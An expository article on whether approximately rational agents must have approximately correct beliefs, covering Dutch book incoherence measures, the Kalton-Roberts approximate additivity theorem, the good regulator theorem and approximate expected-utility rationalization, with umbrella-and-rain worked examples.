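# Must an imperfectly rational agent have approximately correct beliefs? Error-bound and resource-bounded versions of the theorems

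## The exact theorems and three ways of falling short of them

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to its desires and beliefs. An agent here is anything that selects among actions, such as a person, a firm, a thermostat or a trained neural network. Some of the field's best-known results start from an agent whose choices meet a list of strict conditions and derive a probability for every event the agent might be unsure of. Related results, with roots in cybernetics, start from an agent that performs well and derive a model of its surroundings.

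No person or machine meets the conditions exactly. How much of the conclusion still holds when an agent meets them only roughly depends on what "roughly" means.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, and preferences are coherent if they obey the axioms of expected utility theory. In that theory, an agent ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability.

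### From choices to utilities and probabilities

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four axioms under which an agent's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery doesn't change their order. An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function reproduces its ranking. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

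The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The example contains nothing about the traveller's beliefs, because the theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives only utilities.

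People break the axioms in predictable ways. In the best-known case, due to Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. The switch violates independence because the 66 tickets pay the same under either option in both rounds, and no utility function fits both choices.

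Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers choices where the odds are not given, as they rarely are outside casinos. His agent ranks "acts", each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Most of what follows uses the encyclopedia's example of a walk in uncertain weather. The utilities in brackets are illustrative and do not come from the encyclopedia.

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
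| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable stroll (1) | miserable wet stroll (0) |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable stroll (0.6) | comfortable stroll (0.6) |

If the walker's credence in rain is p, leaving the umbrella has expected utility 1 − p and taking it has 0.6. She should take it when p is above 0.4. So an observer who knows her utilities and sees her take it learns that her credence in rain is at least 0.4.

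A single choice yields only an inequality. Savage got an exact number by letting the agent rank a very large range of acts. For example, the walker might choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if one of k tickets out of a hundred is drawn. If she regards the tickets as equally likely and is indifferent when k is 30, her credence in rain is 0.3. Savage's axioms make such comparisons work in general. One requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather stake it on, and another requires that the world divide finely enough for the comparisons to fix an exact number. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine a unique probability function, along with a utility function, and she ranks acts by the expected utility these give. Results of this form are called representation theorems.

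The exact theorems require a highly idealised agent, which must have opinions even about acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe Savage's subject as an idealised rational agent and object that his proofs need problematic assumptions beyond the plausible axioms. The probabilities that fit an agent's choices, its as-if beliefs, may also differ from what the agent really thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept this, but add that inference to the best explanation favours taking the fitted probabilities as the agent's beliefs.

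### Bets that lose whatever happens

The Dutch book theorem assumes that an agent with credence q in a proposition will buy or sell, for q dollars, a bet that pays one dollar if the proposition is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the agent loses money however things turn out. According to the theorem, if the agent's prices violate the probability axioms, someone can construct a Dutch book against the agent.

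The smallest example comes from *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology. An agent has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells it a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one bet pays, so the agent loses two cents.

A bookmaker can also exploit an agent whose credences in incompatible events don't add up. Suppose the agent has credence 0.3 that Red will win a race, 0.3 that Blue will win, and 0.5 that one or the other will. The bookmaker sells it a $1 bet on Red and a $1 bet on Blue for 30 cents each, and buys from it a $1 bet on "Red or Blue" for 50 cents. If either horse wins, the agent collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. If neither wins, no bet pays. In every case the agent loses 10 cents, which matches the 0.1 by which its credences fail to add up. Because the loss grows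 with the error, the Dutch book is a natural starting point for measuring how incoherent an agent is.

In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti had already called credences open to a Dutch book incoherent and the rest coherent.

The phrase "sure loss" overstates the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its longer entry on these arguments. The loss is sure only if somebody places and settles the bets, and an agent can decline to gamble. A confused bookmaker could also take the other side of every bet, and then the agent with the two credences of 0.51 would be certain to gain two cents. It is safer to read the theorem as a test of whether credences fit together than as a prediction that the agent will lose money. It tests only that, so an agent in the middle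 of the Atacama desert passes with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain, even though rain is very unlikely there.

### The good regulator theorem, and how much less it proves

The results so far concern consistency, whereas Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) starts from performance. In their setting, a regulator is anything that responds to a system so as to keep the outcome steady. A thermostat is a regulator, and so is the brain of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, which is one of their own examples. They call a regulator optimal when it makes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how scattered the outcome is, as low as possible.

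Conant and Ashby's proof supposes that, in some state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes responds in one way and sometimes in another, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response with the more common outcome would then make the outcomes less scattered, which is impossible if the regulator is already optimal. So all the responses it makes in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can always use the same one without changing the outcome. Its response is then a function of the system's state. For example, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. They called this function a model of the system, and concluded that model-making had gone "from optional to compulsory".

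Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims. Judging by the proof, it does not. Conant and Ashby themselves granted that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also objected that the proof assumes the regulator already observes the full state of the system, which leaves it nothing to infer. He added that "model" is used so broadly that a device that simply copies its input to its output qualifies, however complicated the system is.

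Wentworth then repaired the argument in stages. If the regulator has only some data about the system, the simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly as if it computed the probabilities of the system's states given the data and then acted on those probabilities alone. This is still only an equivalence in behavior, so the regulator need not actually carry out the computation.

Wentworth added further conditions that force the regulator to contain a model. The regulator must decide optimally, receive information in stages, store no more than it needs, and face a sufficiently varied set of later problems. For example, the walker reads a long weather report in the morning and may keep only a short note of it. In the evening someone offers her one umbrella, which might be anything from a light folding one to a beach parasol, and she must decide whether to carry it. For any two different probabilities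 of rain, some umbrella is worth carrying under one and not under the other. Her note must therefore distinguish every probability of rain from every other if she is to choose correctly whatever umbrella she is offered. If the note is also to be as short as possible, it must record nothing else, so it is the probability of rain in some notation.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), by contrast, weakened the meaning of "model" until the theorem held for every good regulator. They count an agent as regulating successfully if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently in response to sensory input. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues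 account for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their jobs without any apparent model. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent.

With the two repairs, an observer can either attribute some belief to any successful agent or prove that a substantial belief exists inside an agent that is optimal over a rich set of problems.

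### Policies, hidden states and regret

Modern versions of the performance argument use the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error. Its standard model of a task that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action. Usually there is also a reward for each step and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. For a commuter, the state might be today's weather and whether the umbrella is at home or at the office. Carrying the umbrella or leaving it affects both today's comfort and tomorrow's state.

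A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) let the policy depend on the history so far and on the goal the agent is given. They also assume that the agent fully observes the state, but often part of the state is hidden, meaning that it affects what happens next but the agent's senses do not reveal it. For example, if the commuter works in a windowless basement, she has to infer the weather from colleagues' wet coats.

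Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible policy's. Richens and colleagues use a fractional version, the failure rate δ. The agent must achieve each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best policy's probability of achieving it. If the best policy gets the commuter home dry with probability 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the agent must do so with probability at least 0.81.

Regret compares an agent's performance with that of the best policy in the actual environment, so it depends on what the world is like, whereas coherence depends only on how the agent's attitudes fit together. Most of the difference between the two kinds of theorem comes from this contrast.

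### Nearly coherent, nearly optimal, short of computation

An agent is nearly coherent if it violates the axioms by a small measured amount. It is nearly optimal if its regret is small. It is resource-bounded if it has limited computation, memory or attention for making decisions. These properties often occur together in practice, and people tend to conflate them as "approximately rational", but they support different conclusions about belief.

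Suppose that, in the table of walks, the true chance of rain is 0.3 every day. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 0.7 on average and taking it 0.6. A walker whose credences are 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain is perfectly coherent, so no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against her. But she carries her umbrella every day and is worse off by 0.1 a day on average, because her belief is false. If her credences are instead 0.9 and 0.12, she is slightly incoherent, and a bookmaker can take two cents from her. Subtracting 0.01 from each credence gives her a proper probability function again, at 0.89 and 0.11, but she is still badly wrong about the weather. Near-coherence guarantees at most that her credences are close to some probability function, and the axioms do not determine which one or whether it resembles the world.

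Conversely, an agent can perform well on the tasks being measured and still have incoherent preferences. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page from an online encyclopedia with articles on AI alignment, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It will pay $50 for a taxi on each leg and end up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. A second walker could have these preferences and still always make the right decision about umbrellas. Her regret would not reflect those preferences, because regret counts only the tasks that someone has chosen to measure.

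We can infer little from her record so far, even about her credence in rain. Leaving this umbrella at home is the right decision for anyone whose credence is below 0.4, so hers could be 0.3, 0.05 or zero.

A wider range of tasks changes that. Let c be the utility of a walk with a particular umbrella, from 0 for the parasol to 1 for one so light that she doesn't notice it. The right decision is to take the umbrella whenever c exceeds 0.7, the true chance of a dry day. Suppose the walker is imperfect but never loses more than a small amount ε on any umbrella. Then she must take every umbrella with c above 0.7 + ε and leave every umbrella with c below 0.7 − ε, since the opposite choice would lose her more than ε. Between those values she may do either. An observer who sees where she switches can infer the true chance of a dry day to within ε, because regret is measured against the real weather.

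So if her decisions are near-optimal, anyone can compute from them a number close to the truth, though she may or may not hold that number as a belief. The argument needs no axioms about her preferences, but it does need a bound on her regret for every umbrella in the range, and the range must include the point where the right decision changes. Richens and colleagues' theorem about general agents relies on the same sort of either-or choice.

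Unlike incoherence and regret, which measure the size of an error, a shortage of computation is a cause of error, and it can produce either or both. Take a logical truth whose proof nobody has found. Stronger versions of the probability axioms require credence 1 in it, and anything less exposes the agent to a sure loss. Yet someone with no idea whether it is provable seems quite reasonable in giving it 0.5. The evidence for full confidence exists, in a sense, but extracting it takes more computation than the agent has.

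Arbital gives a subtler example. Someone asks a mathematical agent how probable a certain theorem is, and then how probable it is that the theorem and a particular lemma are both true. Mentioning the lemma may suggest a proof, which would make the second answer higher than the first, although a conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts. The agent has thought for longer between the two answers but has received no new evidence about the world.

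Such an agent cannot be perfectly coherent, but Arbital argues that it should come to look coherent to human observers. Circular taxi rides waste money, and any process that improves the agent strongly and generally enough, whether training, evolution or the agent's own second thoughts, will tend to remove waste that is easy to notice. An incoherence that a human can predict in advance is easy to notice. The argument is plausible for harmful mistakes, but, as Arbital acknowledges, these processes would not be driven to remove an incoherence that does the agent no harm. The argument makes it reasonable to expect a heavily trained system to be nearly coherent, but it doesn't indicate how nearly.

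### What an exact theorem leaves open

All the classical results have the form "if the agent meets these conditions exactly, then it has these beliefs". One pair of choices like Allais's is enough to violate the conditions, and then nothing follows from the theorem about whether the agent's beliefs are probabilistic, either exactly or roughly.

This matters because systems of practical interest do not meet the conditions. Richens and colleagues observe that real agents are "rarely optimal", particularly on long tasks in complicated environments, and that current agents do not satisfy the rationality axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Neither theorem applies to a language model that gives inconsistent answers to two wordings of the same gamble, however well it does elsewhere.

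A small departure from a theorem's conditions may lead to a large departure from its conclusion. Conant and Ashby's proof, for example, derives a contradiction from the fact that nothing can beat an optimal regulator. A regulator whose outcomes are very slightly more scattered than the minimum can be beaten, so the contradiction doesn't arise, and the proof gives no bound on how far the regulator's behaviour might stray from a function of the system's state. Some theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are nearly met, but others don't, so each approximate version needs its own proof.

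An approximate version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would show that an agent that obeys weakened axioms usually picks the option with higher expected utility, or one close to it. An approximate version of the good regulator theorem would show that a regulator within some margin of the best behaves like one that tracks the system's variables with limited error. The useful part of each result would be how large an error in the conclusion a given error in the assumptions can produce.

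## Nearly coherent credences and the nearest probability function

For credences, we can calculate exactly how much an error in the assumptions affects the conclusion. If the most a bookmaker can be sure of winning from an agent is small, then the agent's credences are close to some probability function. With suitable units, this guaranteed win equals the distance from the credences to the nearest probability function.

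### Measuring how exploitable an agent is

The Dutch book theorem only distinguishes coherent credences from incoherent ones. The size of the guaranteed loss alone can't measure how incoherent they are, because a bookmaker can double the loss by doubling the bets. An agent with credence 0.51 in both a statement and its negation loses two cents on $1 bets but two dollars on $100 bets. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 1998) therefore divides the guaranteed loss by the amount invested in the bets. The highest ratio a bookmaker can achieve is the agent's rate of incoherence.

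If the agent buys a $1 bet for 60 cents, the investment can be counted as the agent's possible loss (60 cents), the bookmaker's possible loss (40 cents), or the whole stake ($1). The 1998 paper used the two possible losses, and *Measures of incoherence* (2002), by the same three authors, added the stake.

Their example is an agent with credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. The bookmaker sells it two bets for 30 cents each, one paying 50 cents if A is true and the other paying 50 cents if A is false. The agent pays 60 cents and gets back 50 either way, so it loses 0.1 per dollar of stakes. If we instead divide the 10-cent loss by the total the agent could have lost on the two bets taken separately, the rate is 1/6, and if we divide by the total the bookmaker could have lost, it is 1/4. Unequal stakes reduce the bookmaker's guaranteed profit. With 60 cents on A and 40 on not-A, the agent breaks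 even if A is true, so its loss is no longer guaranteed.

Measuring an agent's losses against its possible loss works poorly in extreme cases. An agent with any credence above zero in a contradiction will pay for a bet that cannot win, and it loses everything it put at risk. Its loss rate relative to its possible loss is therefore 1, whether its credence is 0.01 or 0.9. Relative to the stake, the rate equals the credence, which is more sensible, so the rest of this section measures losses against stakes.

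These rates also apply to people who never state a credence. Schervish and colleagues considered a statistician who makes one noisy measurement to decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and who always accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this policy is best for someone with credence 0.76 that the quantity is 0. When the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone with credence 0.67. The instrument's noise level is not evidence about the quantity, so the two credences should match. An opponent who trades on the difference can guarantee a profit of about 8% of what the statistician puts at risk.

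### Why the loss equals the distance

Staffel and De Bona, together and separately, connected these betting measures to a more direct one, the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of total stakes equals the largest gap between the agent's credences and the nearest probability function, meaning the one that makes this largest gap as small as possible. They used linear programming duality and credited Nau with similar results from 1981. For a finite set of events, the minimax theorem gives a short proof.

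Call the events A₁ to Aₘ and the agent's credences in them q₁ to qₘ. The bookmaker chooses a stake λᵢ for each event. A positive stake means that the agent buys the bet and a negative one that it sells. Ignoring signs, the stakes may total at most one dollar. Let vᵢ be 1 if Aᵢ turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. The agent's loss is then

λ₁(q₁ − v₁) + λ₂(q₂ − v₂) + … + λₘ(qₘ − vₘ).

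The guaranteed loss is the smallest value this sum takes across all the ways the world could turn out, and the bookmaker wants to make it as large as possible.

Suppose an opponent sees the stakes and then picks how the world turns out, to keep the agent's loss low. If the opponent picks at random, according to some probability function p, the agent's average loss is the same sum with p(Aᵢ) in place of each vᵢ. Picking at random doesn't help the opponent, because an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. So the bookmaker can still guarantee exactly the same amount.

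In this game the bookmaker moves first. The payoff is linear in the stakes and in the probabilities, and each player can choose any mixture of two permitted choices. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in such a game the bookmaker would do no better and no worse by moving second:

max over λ of min over p = min over p of max over λ.

A bookmaker who moves second knows p and does best by putting the whole dollar on the event with the largest gap between qᵢ and p(Aᵢ). The agent then loses exactly that gap. The opponent expects this and picks the p that makes the largest gap as small as possible. That p is the nearest probability function, so the guaranteed loss equals its distance from the agent's credences.

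Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. A probability function that gives A the value x differs from these credences by |0.6 − x| and |x − 0.4|. The larger difference is smallest at x = 0.5, where both are 0.1. The nearest probability function therefore assigns 0.5 to each, and its distance of 0.1 from the agent's credences matches the loss of 10 cents per dollar.

With more events, each credence may have to move less. The agent in the horse race had credence 0.3 in Red, 0.3 in Blue and 0.5 in "Red or Blue". It lost 10 cents on three $1 bets, or about 3.3 cents per dollar staked. Lowering the first two credences by about 0.033 and raising the third by the same amount makes the first two sum to the third.

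The distance changes if the bookmaker can stake up to a dollar on each bet, instead of facing a limit on the total. A bookmaker who knows p will then put a full dollar on every event that has a gap, and will collect the sum of the gaps instead of the largest one. The same minimax argument shows that the guaranteed loss equals the smallest sum of gaps, as De Bona and Finger also proved. For the credences of 0.6 and 0.6, that sum is 0.2.

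Under this second measure, there can be more than one nearest probability function. Changing credences of 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.4 and 0.6 takes the same total change of 0.2. The size of the loss therefore doesn't determine which of these pairs of credences to attribute to the agent.

The choice of limit also affects what "slightly exploitable" means. Suppose an agent has credence 0.51 in each of 100 unrelated statements and 0.51 in each of their negations. It loses at most one cent per dollar of total stakes, however many statements there are. But if the bookmaker can stake a dollar on every credence, the agent loses two dollars. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, looked for a measure of overall incoherence and settled on one betting measure and the distance that matches it. The sum of the gaps seems the better choice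 for overall incoherence, since it grows as the agent makes more mistakes. The largest gap is better for someone who needs every credence to be nearly right.

### Checking events two at a time

Finding the largest guaranteed loss requires considering all the credences at once, across every way the world could turn out, which can take an impractical amount of computation. A simpler check is to compare the agent's credence in "one or the other" of two events that can't both happen with the sum of its credences in each. Even if these always differ by at most ε, it isn't obvious that the credences as a whole are close to a coherent set.

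An additive function is one whose values for incompatible events add up exactly. The natural way to build one is to take the agent's credence in each basic possibility and add these up to get a value for every larger event, but errors can accumulate. An event with n basic possibilities takes n − 1 additions, so the result can differ from the agent's own credence in that event by as much as (n − 1)ε.

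Suppose, for example, that a raffle has 100 tickets and the agent's credence that the winner is in a given group of k tickets is 0.00999k + 0.001. Its credence that some ticket wins is exactly 1, and its credences in any two separate groups add up to only 0.001 more than its credence in the combined group. But its credences in the individual tickets add up to 1.099, so the natural construction is off by 0.099, which is 99 times the error for two groups. A better construction gives every ticket probability 0.01. Each group's probability is then within 0.001 of the agent's credence in it.

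The errors in the raffle follow a simple pattern, so a good repair is easy to find. Kalton and Roberts proved in 1983 that a good repair always exists. If a function gives the impossible event the value 0 and passes every check on disjoint events (events that can't happen together) to within ε, then some additive function is within Kε of it on every event. The constant K doesn't depend on the number of events. Gnacik, Guzik and Kania (2020), in *Approximate Modularity*, call the theorem "rather surprising". According to *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2016), Chierichetti, Das, Dasgupta and Kumar didn't know of the theorem when they proved a bound in 2015 that grows with the logarithm of the number of basic possibilities.

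Mathematicians have lowered the constant several times, most recently in Ho and Kania's *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (2026). Some of the bounds are for slightly different versions of the problem.

| Result | Pairs of events checked | Upper bound on the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Kalton and Roberts, 1983 | disjoint | 44.5 |
| Bondarenko, Prymak and Radchenko, 2013 | disjoint | 38.8 |
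| Feige and colleagues | disjoint, but the approximating function may give the impossible event a non-zero value | 24 |
| Feige and colleagues | all pairs, including overlapping ones, with the same allowance | 12.65 |
| Ho and Kania | disjoint | 18.70835 |

For overlapping events, the check compares the sum of the credences in A and B with the sum of the credences in "A or B" and "A and B".

The bound does not depend on the number of basic possibilities because of how the proof cuts events up and reassembles them. We first subtract the closest additive function from the credences and let M be the largest remaining error. Since no additive function comes closer, some events must have error +M and others −M, balanced so that no shift of weight could reduce the largest error. From these events we can build a large collection whose errors are all near +M, and in which no basic possibility appears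 very often. We then cut each event in the collection into a few pieces and join the pieces into a smaller number of new events, never joining two pieces that overlap. We can do this using expander graphs, which are networks in which every small set of points has many neighbours.

One of the graphs that Ho and Kania use cuts each event into 4 pieces and joins the pieces 12 at a time, so 300 events become 100. Let M be the largest error of any event, and suppose that each of the 300 has exactly that error, for a total of 300M. The 100 new events have a total error of at most 100M, so the cutting and joining must have reduced the total by at least 200M. That took 900 cuts and 1,100 joins, each of which can change the total by at most ε. So 200M is at most 2,000ε, and M is at most 10ε. This bound doesn't depend on the number of basic possibilities, because the number of pieces per event doesn't.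 Ho and Kania's bound for the theorem itself is higher than 10ε, because preparing the initial collection introduces further errors.

Gnacik and colleagues proved that the constant is at least 3, improving on a bound of 1.5 that Pawlik published in 1987. They divide the basic possibilities into n equal blocks. Their function gives the value 3 to any event that contains at least one whole block and something from every other block, 0 to the impossible event, and 1 to every other event. For any two disjoint events, the value of their union differs from the sum of their values by at most 1. There are n events that each combine a different whole block with one possibility from every other block, and the function gives each of them the value 3. But an additive function has to divide a limited total among the blocks, because together they make up the certain event. If the blocks are large, the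 single possibilities can be chosen to add almost nothing, so the average value of the n events is close to zero when n is large. The additive function therefore differs from theirs by nearly 3 on at least one of these events.

The additive function in the theorem may also not be a probability function, because it can give some events slightly negative values and its value for the certain event may not be exactly 1. Suppose the agent's credences all lie between 0 and 1, with credence 1 in the certain event, and let δ be the distance from the credences to the additive function. Setting the negative weights of basic possibilities to zero raises no event's value by more than δ, and rescaling the total to 1 then changes no event's value by more than 2δ. The resulting probability function is therefore within 4δ of the credences.

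With Ho and Kania's constant, an agent that passes every check to within 0.001 has credences within 0.075 of a probability function. If it passes only to within 0.01, the bound rises to 0.75, which is nearly useless. The known bound may be much larger than necessary, since the constant could be anywhere from 3 to 18.7. The theorem also assumes that the agent passes every check. With only 20 basic possibilities, there are more than 1.7 billion pairs of disjoint events, so a tester who tries a few thousand of them can't apply the theorem.

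Finding the nearby function is also harder than proving that it exists. Suppose an agent's credences are within Δ of an additive function, and an observer tries to find such a function by asking for the agent's credences in particular events. Feige and colleagues give a method that uses a number of questions proportional to n, the number of basic possibilities, and has an error of at most order Δ√n. Chierichetti and colleagues had shown that no method can guarantee a much smaller error unless the number of questions grows faster than any power of n. An observer with limited time may therefore find a much worse approximation than the best one.

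### Rare conditions

An agent's conditional credence in A given B is its credence in A on the supposition that B is true. If the agent's credence in B is above zero, coherence requires the conditional credence to equal its credence in A and B together divided by its credence in B. When that credence in B is small, the division turns small errors into large ones.

Suppose the walker now lives somewhere dry. She has credence 0.01 that there will be a storm, 0.009 that a storm will come and break her umbrella, and 0.009 that a storm will come and her umbrella will survive. The last two should add up to 0.01, but they add up to 0.018, which is 0.008 too high. A bookmaker who bets with her on all three, at a stake of one dollar each, is certain to win 0.8 cents, which is less than 0.3 cents per dollar staked. The nearest probability function differs from her credences by at most 0.0027 on any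 of the three propositions.

Given a storm, however, her credence is 0.9 that the umbrella will break and also 0.9 that it will survive. The nearest probability function assigns 0.5 to both. Her credences conditional on a storm are therefore badly incoherent, even though her unconditional credences are almost perfectly coherent. She needs the conditional ones when she sees the clouds and has to decide whether to go out.

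If every credence is within δ of a probability function, a conditional credence calculated by division is off by at most 2δ divided by the agent's credence in the condition. For the storm, this bound is 0.53, and the actual error is 0.4. If her credence in the condition were 0.5, the same δ would give a bound of only about 0.01.

A bookmaker can't expose errors in conditional credences any better when the agent states those credences directly. A bet on the umbrella given a storm is called off if no storm comes, so it can add little to a guaranteed loss. De Bona and Finger extend their equality to conditional credences, but their distance measure multiplies each conditional error by the probability of its condition. An agent's rate of incoherence can therefore be low even if its credences conditional on improbable events are very bad.

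An agent that learns constantly relies on its conditional credences, which determine what it will believe after seeing new evidence. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, gives an example in which evidence reverses which of two agents is less incoherent. Ann and Ben are unsure how strongly a coin favours tails, and each spreads credence over the possible biases. Ben's credences add up to π instead of 1, and Ann's add up to infinity, so Ben is less incoherent. They toss the coin once and multiply their credence in each bias by the probability that bias gives the result. Ben's total becomes about 1.57 whichever way the coin lands. Ann's total stays infinite if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads her total becomes exactly 1, which makes her perfectly coherent and Ben the more incoherent of the two.

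Babic concludes that comparisons of incoherence depend too much on luck. The example is less worrying than it looks, because it requires an agent with infinite total credence and a version of Bayes' rule that omits the usual rescaling of the total to 1. With rescaling, Ben would become coherent after either result. Babic replies that rescaling would erase the incoherence that the measure is meant to compare. Even so, the example shows that a measurement of incoherence made before the evidence comes in may not hold afterwards.

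### Nearly coherent and still wrong

The opponent in the minimax proof may choose any probability function, so the one nearest to the agent's credences can be far from the facts. But coherence has some connection with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the agent's credences and the truth values, which are 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A score 0.52 whether or not A is true. Moving halfway to the nearest probability function, to 0.55 and 0.55, lowers the score to 0.505 in both cases, and moving to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers it to 0.5.

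De Bona and Staffel (2017) proved in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that, for suitable measures, some ways of becoming less incoherent always make an agent more accurate. The halfway move also reduces the bookmaker's guaranteed winnings from 0.1 to 0.05 per dollar. Staffel argued in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* that incoherent agents can always make some move that both improves their accuracy and reduces their guaranteed losses, though Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks her argument needs a small change.

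These guaranteed gains can be tiny compared with the errors that remain. The walker with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.12 in no rain has a Brier score of 1.5844 on a dry day. Moving to the nearest probability function, 0.89 and 0.11, improves the score only to 1.5842, while a walker with credences 0.3 and 0.7 would score 0.18. Credences of 0.9 and 0.12 are ten times closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, but their score on a dry day is about three times as bad.

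## Nearly coherent preferences and the beliefs they reveal

A credence is a number, so an error in it has a size, but a preference only ranks one option above another. When a ranking breaks one of Savage's axioms, the violation is just as great if the options are almost equally good as if they are far apart in value. To say that an agent breaks the axioms "a little", we need something besides the ranking to measure with. Economists have mostly used budgets and prices.

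In the usual setup, a person spends a fixed sum on claims that pay out in different states of the world. Suppose the walker can buy rain claims, which pay a dollar each if it rains tomorrow, and dry claims, which pay a dollar each if it doesn't. The prices and her budget change from day to day, and an observer records what she buys.

### Shrinking budgets and shifting beliefs

The most widely used measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. It measures how far an observer must shrink a person's budgets, on paper, before the person's purchases become consistent.

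On Monday a rain claim costs $2 and a dry claim $1, and the walker spends $12 on 5 rain claims and 2 dry ones. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $12 on 2 rain claims and 5 dry ones. On each day she could have bought the other day's bundle for $9 and kept $3, so she ranks Monday's bundle above Tuesday's on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday. If we shrink Tuesday's budget to $9, Monday's bundle would have used all of it, and the contradiction goes away. Her index is 9/12, or 0.75. Someone with no contradictions has an index of 1.

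The index tests whether the person is maximising some utility function, not necessarily an expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that this makes it the wrong tool for expected utility theory. Two more days of shopping illustrate the problem. On Wednesday a rain claim again costs $2 and a dry claim $1, and the walker spends $28 on 10 rain claims and 8 dry ones. On Thursday both cost $1, and she spends $7 on 3 rain claims and 4 dry ones. She couldn't have afforded Wednesday's bundle on Thursday, so the two purchases don't contradict each other, and her index for the two days is 1.

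But if she is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, no single credence explains both purchases. On Wednesday she was going to have more money if it rained, so the last dollar she would get in rain was worth no more to her than the last dollar she would get in dry weather. She still paid twice as much for it, so she must have thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, which is a credence of at least 2/3. On Thursday, with equal prices, she bought more dry claims, so her credence in rain was at most 1/2. Shrinking her budgets doesn't remove this conflict, because it comes from the relative prices.

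Echenique and colleagues instead let credences differ between purchases and look for the smallest variation that accounts for all the purchases. A set of purchases is within e of expected utility if it meets two conditions. One risk-averse utility function, combined with a possibly different probability function for each purchase, must make every purchase the best available. The odds between any two states must also not differ between purchases by more than a factor of 1 + e. The smallest e is 0 for someone who fits the theory exactly. It is 1 for the walker, because her odds have to move from 1:1 to 2:1.

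We get the same number if we keep her credence fixed and suppose instead that she misread Wednesday's prices, or that a rainy dollar was worth twice as much to her that day. Echenique and colleagues prove that if one of these three kinds of error can explain the purchases with a given e, so can the other two. An observer who sees only the purchases therefore can't tell an unstable belief from an unstable desire or a misread price.

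They also prove a kind of result that the exact theorems lack. When the probabilities are known, expected utility theory implies that a risk-averse person buys more in one state than in another only if the first state's price, divided by its probability, is no higher than the second's. The relaxed version lets it be higher by a factor of up to 1 + e, and applies a matching limit to chains of comparisons that run through several purchases. Purchases pass the relaxed test if and only if they are within e of expected utility. A parallel theorem covers unknown probabilities. So for purchases of this kind, an error in satisfying the axiom leads to an error of the same size in the beliefs, without the large constant that appeared when we checked credences two events at a time.

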